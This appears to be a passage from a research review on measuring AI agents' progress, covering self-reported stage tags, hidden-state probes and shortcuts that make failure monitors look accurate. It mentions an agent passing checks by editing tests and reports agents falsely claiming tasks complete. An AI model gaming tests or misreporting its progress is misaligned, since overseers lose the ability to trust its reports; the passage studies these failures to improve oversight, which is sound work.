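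Proving theorems in Lean avoids most of the difficulties of other text tasks. The statements left to prove describe the state well, the goal is always to have none left, and every step is a single command that Lean checks. But the training targets come from the shortest proof that a search program found, so the estimate is neither a purely behavioural distance nor an optimal one. The training and test data also contain only completed proofs, so the test errors don't show what the model would predict at a dead end.

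Contrastive methods also exist for text, but they don't estimate the distance to a goal. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) uses the contrastive loss to pick out the state that follows a given action from among 127 others, so it predicts only one step ahead.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a monitor to match each task with the agent's sequence of actions, using sequences for other tasks as negatives. A second part of the monitor learns which sequences are well formed. GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps into some of the test sequences. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of faulty sequences it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.96 for sequences of 2 to 5 steps and 0.87 for sequences of 11 or more.

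The monitor also caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections, but these contained no normal runs, so they can't be used to measure its false alarm rate. In any case, a sequence can suit its task perfectly whether the agent is nearly finished or has barely started.

### Building a distance for a coding task

Anyone building a temporal distance for text agents would need a way to encode states and goals, recordings that include failures, and a unit for steps. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug that puts the wrong date on invoices, and its run goes as follows:

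| Call | What the agent does | Minutes | Calls left | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the code that sets the date | 1 | 6 | 44 |
| 2 | Edits the code, but gets the time zone wrong | 1 | 5 | 43 |
| 3 | Runs the tests, and two fail | 20 | 4 | 23 |
| 4 | Reads the two tests | 1 | 3 | 22 |
| 5 | Corrects the time zone | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| 6 | Runs the tests again, and all pass | 20 | 1 | 1 |
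| 7 | Saves the change | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After both call 2 and call 5, a summary of the state might be that the agent has edited the date code but hasn't yet tested the edit. Five calls remain after call 2 and two after call 5, so a network given only the summary would learn to predict 3.5 for both. Including the edited file would help only if the network could recognise the wrong time zone, which is a large part of the task. Including the earlier calls would be easier and would probably help, as it did with proofs, because an edit made after reading the failed tests is more likely to be right.

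The goal is hard to encode because somebody has to think of every requirement. "All tests pass" is easy to check, but at call 5 the agent could make the tests pass by changing them instead of the code, and the distance to that goal would fall from two calls to one either way. The goal therefore also has to require that the tests stay unchanged. A language model could write descriptions of acceptable end states, as it does for Hong and colleagues, but if a description omits a requirement, the distance may be close to zero before the job is done.

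If all the training runs were successful, every run with two failed tests went on to finish. The learned distance would then put an agent that will never fix those tests about four calls from the end. Correcting this requires failed runs, but *TrajAD* (2026) notes that existing data on agents rarely include labelled examples of things going wrong.

A builder could create such examples by copying the repository after each of the first six calls and letting the agent continue 16 times from each copy. If each continuation took as long as the original run did from that point, labelling this 45-minute run would take about 41 hours of agent time. The method also wouldn't work if the agent had emailed the invoices to real customers, because sent emails can't be undone. Temporal-difference learning avoids the reruns, but its errors build up over long tasks.

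The choice of unit changes the result too. After call 2, the agent has made 29% of its calls but used 4% of its time. Running the last tests and saving the change with a single script would have taken one fewer call for the same work. Counting tokens, as Ye and colleagues do, would largely leave out the 40 minutes of testing. Minutes would suit an overseer with a deadline, although they depend on the machine's speed, and tokens would suit one with a budget for running the model.

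Long tasks also make small differences hard to learn. Vélez García and colleagues use a simple test model that divides the distance by the maximum length of a task, so its output lies between −1 and 0. If coding tasks could take up to 1,000 calls, the outputs for two and five remaining calls would differ by only 0.003, which an ordinary prediction error could easily hide.

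## Can progress be read from a language model's own reports or activations?

Building a learned distance for a text agent requires collecting successful and failed runs and describing the goal precisely. An overseer could instead use the agent's own reports of its progress or its activations, the numbers that a language model computes as it reads and writes. Both take less work to obtain, so a learned distance is worth building only if it is more accurate than either.

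### Asking the agent what stage it has reached

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested agents' reports on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to help a simulated customer. They instructed the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags. The last column shows where each tag would apply in the data migration.

| Tag | Meaning | Data migration |
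|---|---|---|
| NEEDS_INFO | Still gathering information | Start |
| READY | About to act, but nothing has changed yet | Start |
| POST_OBS | Something has changed, but the task isn't finished | Backed-up, Migrated or Lost |
| COMPLETED | Nothing remains to be done | Done |

Before reading the agent's tag, a program works out the correct one by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and checking what has changed. The environment doesn't show whether the agent has all the information it needs, so the program accepts either NEEDS_INFO or READY before the first action.

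Even perfectly accurate tags would contain less information than a distance. Backed-up, Migrated and Lost all get the same tag, although Backed-up is twice as far from Done as Migrated is, and the agent can't reach Done from Lost.

Eleven deployments (a model together with the settings under which it runs) attempted the full set of telecom tasks. Four of them added a tag to about 10% of their messages or fewer, and the other seven to at least 93%. Accuracy depended heavily on the stage, as the percentages of correct tags for four deployments show:

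| Deployment | Before acting | Mid-task | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 90.6–99.4 | 5.8–11.5 | 87.3–88.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, wrapper removed | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, wrapper removed | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrap their replies in JSON, which the program that checks the tags rejects. GPT-6 Astra would have scored 0% at every stage if the wrapper had not been removed.

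For the five deployments that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong mid-task tags were for a stage before the first action, and the rest marked the task as complete. An overseer relying on GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.5 would therefore usually think work hadn't started when it was well under way. Their accuracy also fell by a factor of at least 2.5 between the beginning and end of the middle stage, although the correct tag stayed the same.

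GPT-6 Astra was too cautious instead. It often mislabelled finished tasks, always as an earlier stage, but it never claimed completion while work was under way, so its COMPLETED tag was nearly always correct. Some of the errors may come from a different interpretation of "completed". Several tasks end when the agent transfers the customer to a person, which finishes the agent's job without solving the customer's problem. Accuracy differed between these tasks and the rest.

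A wrong report doesn't necessarily mean the work is going badly. In one run, GPT-5.5 completed its task even though both its mid-task tags were READY. In another run, a model reported that its task was done when the connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second, but the task required at least 200.

### Missing reports and wrong reports

Researchers can't choose when a report is due in a natural conversation, so Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a test with 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. Each task has five fixed conversation histories. In four of them the agent should report, each time with a different tag, and in the fifth it should call a tool without reporting. A program records whether the model acted instead of reporting, left out the report, used the wrong format, or named the wrong stage.

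An overseer needs to count missing reports and wrong reports separately because they have different consequences. Suppose two agents each report correctly at 50 of 100 checkpoints. At the remaining 50, the first gives no report and the second gives a wrong one. Both score 50%, but every report the first agent gives is right, so it may only need to be asked again. Only half of the second agent's reports are right, so it needs an independent check.

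In StageIF, six of seven deployments were significantly less reliable before finishing the task than after, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Most of this gap came from missing reports and from tool calls made in place of reports. Models named the wrong stage at no more than 14% of checkpoints just after an action, and at fewer than 2% elsewhere. On τ²-bench, by contrast, nearly all of GPT-4.1's and GPT-5.5's mid-task errors were wrong tags.

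Telling the models the true stage closed at most a sixth of the gap in those six deployments. Much of the failure in StageIF therefore seems to come from models not following the reporting instruction, rather than not knowing the stage.

The reports also changed when progress on the task didn't. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, and false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The models may have been reporting whether they had anything left to do rather than whether the task was finished.

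### Asking how long a task will take

Stage tags don't include an estimate of the remaining time. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to predict how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Dividing by a constant would correct a consistent overestimate, but the size of the error also varied a lot from task to task. The correlation between estimated and true durations was 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o, and not significantly different from zero for the two smaller models.

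GPT-5 also had trouble identifying which of two tasks would take longer. On 11 pairs where the task labelled harder was quicker, it chose correctly only twice. It evidently based its choices on how difficult the tasks sounded.

For six longer tasks, in which an agent used tools to build a web page or debug a project, the estimates of duration were off by a factor of 5 to 10. Estimates made after the tasks were no more accurate. GPT-4o reported 30 seconds for tasks that had run for 10 minutes.

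These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and six agent tasks are a very small sample. The test also asked for seconds, which depend on hardware that a model can't observe. A model might do better if it estimated the remaining steps or had access to a clock. The evidence on percentages isn't encouraging either, since the shopping agents in the RePro experiments gave live estimates that mostly rose with time or barely moved.

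### Reading hidden states with a linear probe

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a hidden state, a vector of a few thousand numbers. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers:

$$\hat{y} = w\cdot h + b,$$

where h is the hidden state and ŷ is the prediction. Researchers run the model on many texts, label each hidden state with the quantity they want to predict, and fit w and b without changing the model. Because the probe can do so little computation of its own, an accurate prediction means that the hidden state already contains the information in a simple form. It doesn't show that the model uses that information. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

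Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025, revised 2026), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, applied probes to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. For token k of a reasoning trace with m tokens, the target was k/m, sorted into ten equal bins. They trained the probes on mathematics traces of up to 16,000 tokens and kept longer traces for testing. The probes on the models' middle layers chose the correct bin this often, compared with 10% for random guessing:

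| Model | Up to 16,000 tokens | Over 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% |

A probe that had learned to count tokens would fail on long traces in this way. In the training data, token 12,000 is always at least three quarters of the way through, but in a trace of 30,000 tokens it is only 40% of the way. A probe could read such a count from the model's hidden states. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on controlling answer length, found that hidden states from the second layer onward encode how long the text is so far.

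To measure how well token counting alone predicts progress, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues divided the number of tokens written so far by the average trace length for the same benchmark. For Qwen3-0.6B on traces of up to 16,000 tokens, this estimate was off by 23.7 percentage points on average, and the best of six probes was off by 19.2. For DeepScaleR-1.5B on longer traces, the estimate was off by 31.7 points and the best probe by 32.0. The probes therefore improve on a token count only in some settings.

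They also trained the models to write their progress as a percentage as they reasoned. On mathematics, the best model's percentages were off by 16 points, compared with 24 for the length estimate. On a set of logic puzzles, the error was again 16 points, but dividing by the median length for each type of puzzle gave an error of only 6. Chance doesn't explain most of the error on mathematics, because when the original version of that model continued eight times from the same point, the true percentage varied by only about 3 points on average.

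### The end of the text

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens remain in a language model's answer. One probe estimates the total length from the last token of the prompt. Subtracting one for each token the model writes turns this estimate into a countdown, which is a stricter baseline than a constant guess. A second probe makes a new prediction from the hidden state at every token. On primary-school mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B, a constant guess was off by 70 tokens on average, the countdown by 44 and the second probe by 37. The second probe beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. In those cases, the hidden state contained information about the remaining length that the initial estimate and the token count didn't provide.

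When the model Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, the probe's estimate of the remaining text rose by 73 tokens on average. At comparable tokens, it fell by about one. An overseer would want a progress signal to respond to setbacks this way. But all 55 cases involved the same word, so the probe may have learned only that longer text tends to follow "Wait".

Both probing studies measure how close the model is to stopping, not how close it is to a correct answer. If a model gives up or settles on a wrong answer, k/m still reaches 1 and the remaining count reaches 0. Merzouk and colleagues also left out every answer that reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, including about a third of Llama's answers on a dataset of long reasoning problems. Their results therefore don't show what the probe would predict for text that goes on and on, which is what an overseer most needs a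 warning about.

Experiments that change the activations also link these readings to the end of the text. *Overclocking LLM Reasoning* (Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) trains a probe to predict the model's relative position within its reasoning and displays the prediction as a progress bar. Pushing the hidden states towards later positions shortened the reasoning, in some cases by a factor of six with the same correct answer. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), a similar adjustment lengthened or shortened reasoning, and small pushes changed accuracy by only about 1%. The remaining length can thus change a lot while the difficulty of the problem stays the same.

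### Success and failure in an agent's hidden states

Probes on agents can use targets that depend on the task instead of the text. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) probed a small model, Llama-2-7B, that they had trained on simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). They labeled each step by letting the agent continue several times from that point and averaging the final rewards.

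Conformal prediction turns these averages into labels by comparing each new value with reference examples, which limits the rate of errors. A step counts as successful if its reward is above the lowest 10% for successful reference steps and fewer than 10% of failing reference steps had a reward at least as high. The rule for failure is the mirror image, and steps that satisfy neither rule get no label.

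Kaur and colleagues trained a separate probe for each step number. All examples for the step-5 probe, for instance, come from step 5, so the probe can't use elapsed time to improve its accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 83% to 100% on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task, from 50% to 100% on new kinds, and from 60% to 95% on ALFWorld. The test sets were probably very small, since every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 examples per step. The test also leaves out the ambiguous steps, which makes it easier than live monitoring, where an overseer needs a reading at every step.

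Like the "promise" score of Xi and colleagues, the probes estimate the chance of success and not the work that remains.

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, studied longer runs, in which two open-weight models worked on real software repositories. There were 22,714 runs, with a median of 52 steps. The researchers ran the project's tests after each edit. They trained probes to predict from the current hidden state whether the code would pass all its tests k steps later, with a separate probe for each k.

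For the current code, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.83, meaning that it gave a random passing version a higher score than a random failing one 83% of the time. Accuracy fell as the probes looked further ahead. These are the approximate AUROCs for one of the models, Laguna-XS.2, where 0.5 is chance:

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
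| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Together, the probes resemble Akella's classifier, which estimates the chance of being at the goal after each number of steps. If the probes were accurate, an overseer could use them to see when the code was likely to start passing, but their predictions 25 steps ahead are too weak for that.

Some of this apparent foresight may also reflect the current code. The median run contained only two edits, and the test result stays the same until the next edit, so the code is often the same 25 steps later. Elapsed time could also help predict the result, because each task starts with code that fails its tests. The AUROC fell to 0.5 when Silva and colleagues shuffled the labels, which shows that the hidden states contain a real signal, but that signal could still come from the current code or the elapsed time.

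### When a reading would count as a distance

Suppose an agent migrates data without a backup, loses it, and then takes one more step to write a final report. The table compares this moment with three moments from successful migrations.

| Moment | Share of run completed | Steps until run ends | Fewest steps to Done | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backed-up, quick run | 0.33 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
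| Backed-up, after nine steps of checking | 0.83 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Migrated, quick run | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lost, final report still to write | 0.50 | 1 | infinite | 0 |

A perfect probe for the share of the run completed would give different readings at the two moments when the agent is at Backed-up, although the same work remains. A perfect probe for the length of the run would give the same reading at Migrated and at Lost. A perfect probe for the chance of success would give a reading that doesn't change when the agent moves from Backed-up to Migrated.

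A reading counts as a distance to the goal only if it tracks the remaining work. It should stay level when an agent repeats a failing test, rise when the agent loses necessary work, and stay high when the agent gives up. On tasks that weren't in the training data, it should also predict the remaining work better than a clock baseline, which uses only the number of steps taken.

*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) compares a probe of an agent's hidden states with a formula that uses only the step number. The target is not progress but how much the agent's early plan still affects its hidden states later in a household task. On tasks outside the training data, the probe explained 85% of the variation and the formula explained 58%. Reporting only the 85% would have made the hidden states look much more informative than they were.

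*ROM* (2026) controls for position more closely. It trained a probe to detect the point where further reasoning on a mathematics problem becomes redundant, using the 20 tokens on either side of that point. A classifier given only the position did no better than chance. The probe's accuracy was still 84.6% after the researchers removed what the wording could predict. This is good evidence that hidden states encode more than the amount of text so far. The probe detects that the useful work is over but doesn't estimate how much is left before then.

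*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests the most suitable target, the length of the shortest route to a goal. GPT-OSS-20B had to navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 cells, and probes of its hidden states predicted this length with an average error of about 3 steps. But always guessing the typical distance would give an error of only about 4 steps in an open 15 by 15 grid with the agent and goal in random cells, and less in a smaller grid. The result isn't strong evidence that the hidden states encode the distance accurately. The shortest route through a small grid is also far easier to calculate than the work left in a software project.

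*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* found that the distance between the text vectors of a state and a goal did not reflect the number of actions needed to get from the state to the goal. The comparison used four standard encoders and covered 21,003 pairs of written states and goals from nine planning domains.

A usable reading would also have to be steady. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, used probes to predict harmful answers and mathematical errors. When the probes read single tokens, the predicted probability changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Averaging over all the tokens so far smoothed the prediction but made it slower to respond as the text grew. A progress signal with the same delay might miss a late setback.

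As of December 2026, no published study appears to show that a probe on a language-model agent measures distance to the goal by these standards. Silva and colleagues recorded much of what such a study would need, including hidden states, test results after every edit, and up to ten runs per task. A researcher could count the steps from each point in a run to the first version that passes all the tests, then train a probe to predict that number. Runs that never pass could count as unfinished, as they do in hazard models. Comparing runs of the same task would keep the probe from relying on task difficulty.

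## How much of a monitor's score comes from elapsed time or task difficulty?

Researchers have mostly checked for shortcuts in failure monitors, which estimate whether a run will fail. The same checks apply to temporal distances, because either signal can look accurate without responding to what the agent does. Failed runs often last longer than successful ones, so a monitor can tell them apart by elapsed time alone. Some tasks are also much harder than others, so a monitor can predict many failures just by recognising the task.

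### How well a clock can do

In robot tests, a run usually ends when the robot succeeds, while other runs continue to a step limit. The monitor gets credit for an alarm at any point in a failed run. Under these rules, a baseline that uses only elapsed time and raises its alarm late enough flags most failures and few successes, because most successful runs have already ended.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, derive the highest score a clock can get. They use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one, so chance is 0.5. Let F_S(τ) be the share of successful runs that have ended by step τ, and F_F(τ) the share of failed runs. An alarm on every run still going after step τ catches 1 − F_F(τ) of the failures and spares F_S(τ) of the successes. With the best choice of τ, the average of the two is

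$$\tfrac12\,(1+D^+), \qquad D^+=\max_\tau\big[F_S(\tau)-F_F(\tau)\big].$$

Suppose ten runs succeed and ten fail, each with a limit of 100 steps. Five of the successful runs end by step 30, nine by step 60 and all ten by step 80. Two of the failed runs crash at step 50, and the other eight reach the limit.

| Alarm after step | Failures caught | Successes spared | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
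| 30 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.85 |
| 80 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.90 |

Here D⁺ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so no clock can score above 0.9. Researchers can calculate this ceiling before building a monitor, because it depends only on the lengths of the runs. Li and colleagues calculated it for 25 published sets of robot runs, and it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. Most of the exceptions came from tests that let the robot continue after succeeding.

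### A clock against a real monitor

They also tested a clock with the same procedure as FIPER, a robot monitor that checks for unfamiliar camera images and uncertain actions. FIPER sets its alarm thresholds using scores from successful calibration runs, and the clock set its thresholds using the lengths of those runs.

| Task | FIPER, balanced accuracy | Clock, balanced accuracy | FIPER, time-weighted | Clock, time-weighted |
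|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

The difference is largest on PushT, where every failed run reached the 38-step limit. Both methods caught nearly all the failures, but FIPER also raised an alarm on 56% of the successful runs, compared with 6% for the clock. On Stacking, run length separated success from failure almost perfectly, but the clock did no better than chance because its alarm step came from the calibration runs and didn't suit the test runs. The ceiling describes the best alarm step chosen with hindsight.

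The time-weighted columns reduce the credit for a caught failure in proportion to how late the alarm comes. In the example with twenty runs, the three alarm steps would score 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58 on this measure, so waiting until step 80 no longer improves the score. On the real tasks, the clock never did significantly better than FIPER by this measure, and it did clearly worse on Stacking and Pretzel. However, a clock with the best possible alarm step would have scored 0.646 on Stacking and 0.570 on PushT, slightly above FIPER on both.

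To confirm that the stopping rule was responsible, Li and colleagues recorded 816 new runs of GR00T N1.7, a robot-control model. When all runs lasted equally long, the clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500, because it could only raise an alarm on every run or on none. When runs ended at success, with nothing else changed, its balanced accuracy was 0.965.

An overseer can also use elapsed time, and a run that has lasted much longer than any successful one probably deserves a look. But elapsed time is available without a monitor, so a monitor is useful only if it adds information. In one test of added value, on 1,248 new runs of two tasks, Li and colleagues added a camera-based score to a monitor that already used the robot's state and actions. The AUROC rose by 0.0035, well below the 0.02 they had set beforehand as the smallest improvement that would matter in practice.

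### Comparing runs that are still going

A method from survival analysis controls for elapsed time. The researcher picks a step, drops the runs that have already ended, and tests whether the monitor can separate the remaining runs that eventually succeed from those that eventually fail. All the remaining runs have lasted equally long at that step, so a score based only on elapsed time would be the same for each run and would do no better than chance.

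Among runs still going at a quarter of the maximum length, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.547 on Sorting, 0.601 on Stacking, 0.533 on PushT and 0.669 on Pretzel. It was reliably above chance on Sorting and Stacking, but not on PushT at any of the points tested. PushChair had too few runs left to measure. Scoring monitors at the quarter mark can also change which one looks best. On Sorting, Li and colleagues ranked five detectors and the clock by their scores on full runs and then at the quarter mark, and 14 of the 15 pairs swapped order. The evidence for a reversal was weaker among the five detectors alone.

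The same problem affects other robot tests. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found that the number of times a robot had replanned predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000, because successful runs took a median of 13 replanning steps and failed runs took 28. When the paper compared only runs still going at the same step, no monitor differed detectably from chance. But with only 14 failures in 500 runs, this comparison would probably have missed a useful signal too. In *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), where every failure was a timeout, limiting a monitor to the early part of each run cut its AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637.

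Some monitors use elapsed time directly. The one in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) raises an alarm when a robot's motion collapses, but only after a time threshold based on how long successful runs usually take. It caught all 208 failures and raised an alarm on 18% of successful runs. A timer set to the same threshold would also have caught all 208, because every alarm came after the threshold. The motion check can only have helped by reducing false alarms.

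*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) compares a monitor for coding agents with a rule that stops any run after a set duration. The monitor is trained partly to predict progress on the project's tests, so it is relatively close to a progress signal. When each method was allowed to wrongly stop 5% of successful runs, each caught seven failing runs that the other missed. At 20%, the monitor alone caught 17 and the duration rule alone caught 5, a statistically significant difference. The monitor therefore improved on the duration rule, but only when it was allowed to stop one in five successful runs.

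### Recognising the task

Another way to control for time is to cut every run of a task to the length of the shortest one. Li and colleagues applied this to 500 robot runs on ten tasks and found that a clock still had an AUROC of 0.587. The clock gave the same score to every run of a given task, so its AUROC could be above 0.5 only because of differences between tasks. A reference that scored each run by its task's failure rate, estimated from other runs, had an AUROC of 0.843.

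Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, explain the problem with two real coding tasks. An agent attempted each one ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. There are ten failures and ten successes in total, which makes 100 pairs:

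| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC, which compares runs from all tasks together, is 90/100 = 0.900. Within each task it is 0.500, because every attempt at a given task has the same score. The predictor could help someone decide which task to give the agent, but not which attempt to stop.

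With more tasks, comparisons between different tasks swamp the rest. If w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and the same model, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{across}}.$$

In the recordings that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w was below 0.07%. Improving a monitor from chance to perfect at telling apart attempts at the same task would therefore raise its pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

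### How much remains within one task

Their largest collection contains 80,036 runs of a coding agent using three Llama-3 models. They trained predictors on what the agent had written and done so far, and tested them on tasks outside the training data.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
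| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate for the task and model, nothing from the run | 0.945 | 0.50 |

Monitors that other researchers had built did no better early on. EarlyEval predicts outcomes so that evaluators can stop runs early. On another collection, which has 67,074 runs of the stronger model Qwen3-Coder-480B, EarlyEval had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had taken any action. After one step, its within-task AUROC on those runs was between 0.49 and 0.52. Across the monitors tested, most early within-task AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.55.

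Prediction improved later in the runs. Some of that improvement could have come from short runs dropping out of the sample, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues repeated the test on 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns. The within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, however, it stayed within 0.01 of chance from the second turn to the twentieth.

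Failures were also easier to predict for weaker agents. In a comparison of 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways, so capability may not be the cause, but the pattern is discouraging for anyone overseeing a strong agent. One possible explanation is that strong agents fail by doing something plausible but wrong, which is harder to detect than a weak agent's visibly aimless actions.

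The researchers replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget, adding simulated monitors of known accuracy, to see how accurate a monitor would have to be. The replay already gave priority to tasks that seemed likely to succeed. Stopping runs after five turns led to more solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. For the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor gave no benefit at budgets between 2 and 10 million tokens. These thresholds apply to saving compute. An overseer who mainly wants to prevent damage might accept a less accurate monitor, since losing a database is worse than interrupting a run.

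### Hidden states, again within one task

Silva and colleagues' recordings of coding agents include ten attempts at each task, so they can be used to test hidden states within a task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran a within-task test of whether hidden states predict eventual success, but they did not test predictions of the number of steps remaining. They trained linear probes on the models' hidden states after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for a Qwen model.

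The probes could predict other targets from hidden states. They recovered the length of the run almost perfectly and, in the best case, identified the code repository without error. For Laguna-XS.2, a baseline using only the token count, its logarithm and the number of turns had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at all four points. Within tasks, that baseline was also at chance.

The Laguna-XS.2 test was precise enough to rule out an early within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but it could have missed a weaker signal. It also excluded runs longer than 16,000 tokens because replaying them would have needed too much memory. On complete runs, predictors based on the agent's visible behaviour reached 0.656, so the recordings contain some information about which attempts fail, but little of it seems to be available in the first ten turns.

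### Hard tasks, weak models and bad runs

A monitor that covers several agents has one more shortcut, which is to recognise the agent. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied seven models that each attempted the same 500 software issues once. They compared predictors trained on the text of the runs with references that ignored what the agent did. These are the AUROCs for the 2,840 runs still going at step 20:

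| Information used | All issues pooled | Within one issue |
|---|---|---|
| How often other models fail the issue | 0.924 | 0.500 |
| Which model is running | 0.567 | 0.724 |
| Which model, plus length so far | 0.607 | 0.648 |
| Full text of the run so far | 0.630 | 0.610 |

The text-based predictor ranks runs on the same issue better than chance, but the runs it compares come from different models. It ranked the pair correctly 69% of the time when the weaker model failed, but only 42% of the time when the stronger one failed. A predictor that responded to the run itself should do better than chance in both cases. This one apparently relied on each model's style or habits as a sign of how good the model was.

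Shi and Assunção then added the predictors' scores to the issue's difficulty and the model's identity. In all 18 versions, the effect on pooled AUROC was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of 0.02. Most of these predictors were simple models of word frequencies, and the largest was a fine-tuned language model with 0.6 billion parameters, so a more capable monitor might detect a signal that these predictors missed.

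In a separate set of repeated runs by two older Llama models, the same model often solved an issue on one attempt and failed it on another. Issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs accounted for 42%. Shi and Assunção didn't test their predictors on these runs, so the study doesn't show whether the predictors could have identified from the text which attempts were going wrong.

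### A test for temporal distances

Some dependence on the task is appropriate for a temporal distance, because a big job has more steps left than a small one and an overseer with a schedule needs to know that. But if the agent has done similar jobs before, the overseer can get a rough estimate from how long those took. An evaluation of a learned distance therefore needs to test whether it responds to what happens in the current run.

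The test needs repeated attempts by the same agent at tasks that weren't in the training data. Suppose an agent attempts one task ten times. Six attempts finish at step 40, two at step 80, and two are still unfinished at a limit of 100 steps. From these lengths alone, a clock baseline would give the following estimates:

| Step | Attempts still going | Share that will finish | Median steps left for those that finish |
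|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80% | 40 |
| 30 | 10 | 80% | 10 |
| 50 | 4 | 50% | 30 |

The estimate of the remaining steps rises between steps 30 and 50 because the quick attempts have ended by then. A similar rise in a learned distance might look like a sign of a problem when it only reflects how long such tasks take. To be useful, the learned distance should predict the remaining steps with a smaller error than the clock does. For a fair comparison, the clock's estimate for each attempt should be based only on other attempts.

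The next comparison is between attempts at the same step. At step 50, the distance should be larger for the two attempts that never finish than for the two that finish at step 80. For attempts i and j at the same task, a suitable score is

$$C(t) = P\big(\hat d_i(t) > \hat d_j(t)\;\big|\;T_i > T_j > t\big),$$

where d̂ is the predicted distance and T is the step at which the attempt finishes. Attempts that never finish count as longer than any that do, and pairs in which neither finishes drop out. With half credit for ties, a clock scores 0.5, and so does a monitor that only recognises the task. In the example, there are four pairs to compare at step 50, and a distance that ordered three of them correctly would score 0.75.

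A monitor can order attempts correctly and still predict inaccurate distances, so the test also has to check calibration. Among attempts that finish, those with a predicted distance of 30 should need about 30 more steps on average. The evaluator must also report how many attempts with that prediction never finish. At step 50, a distance model trained only on successful runs could predict 30 for all four attempts and be perfectly calibrated on the two that finish, even though the other two never finish.

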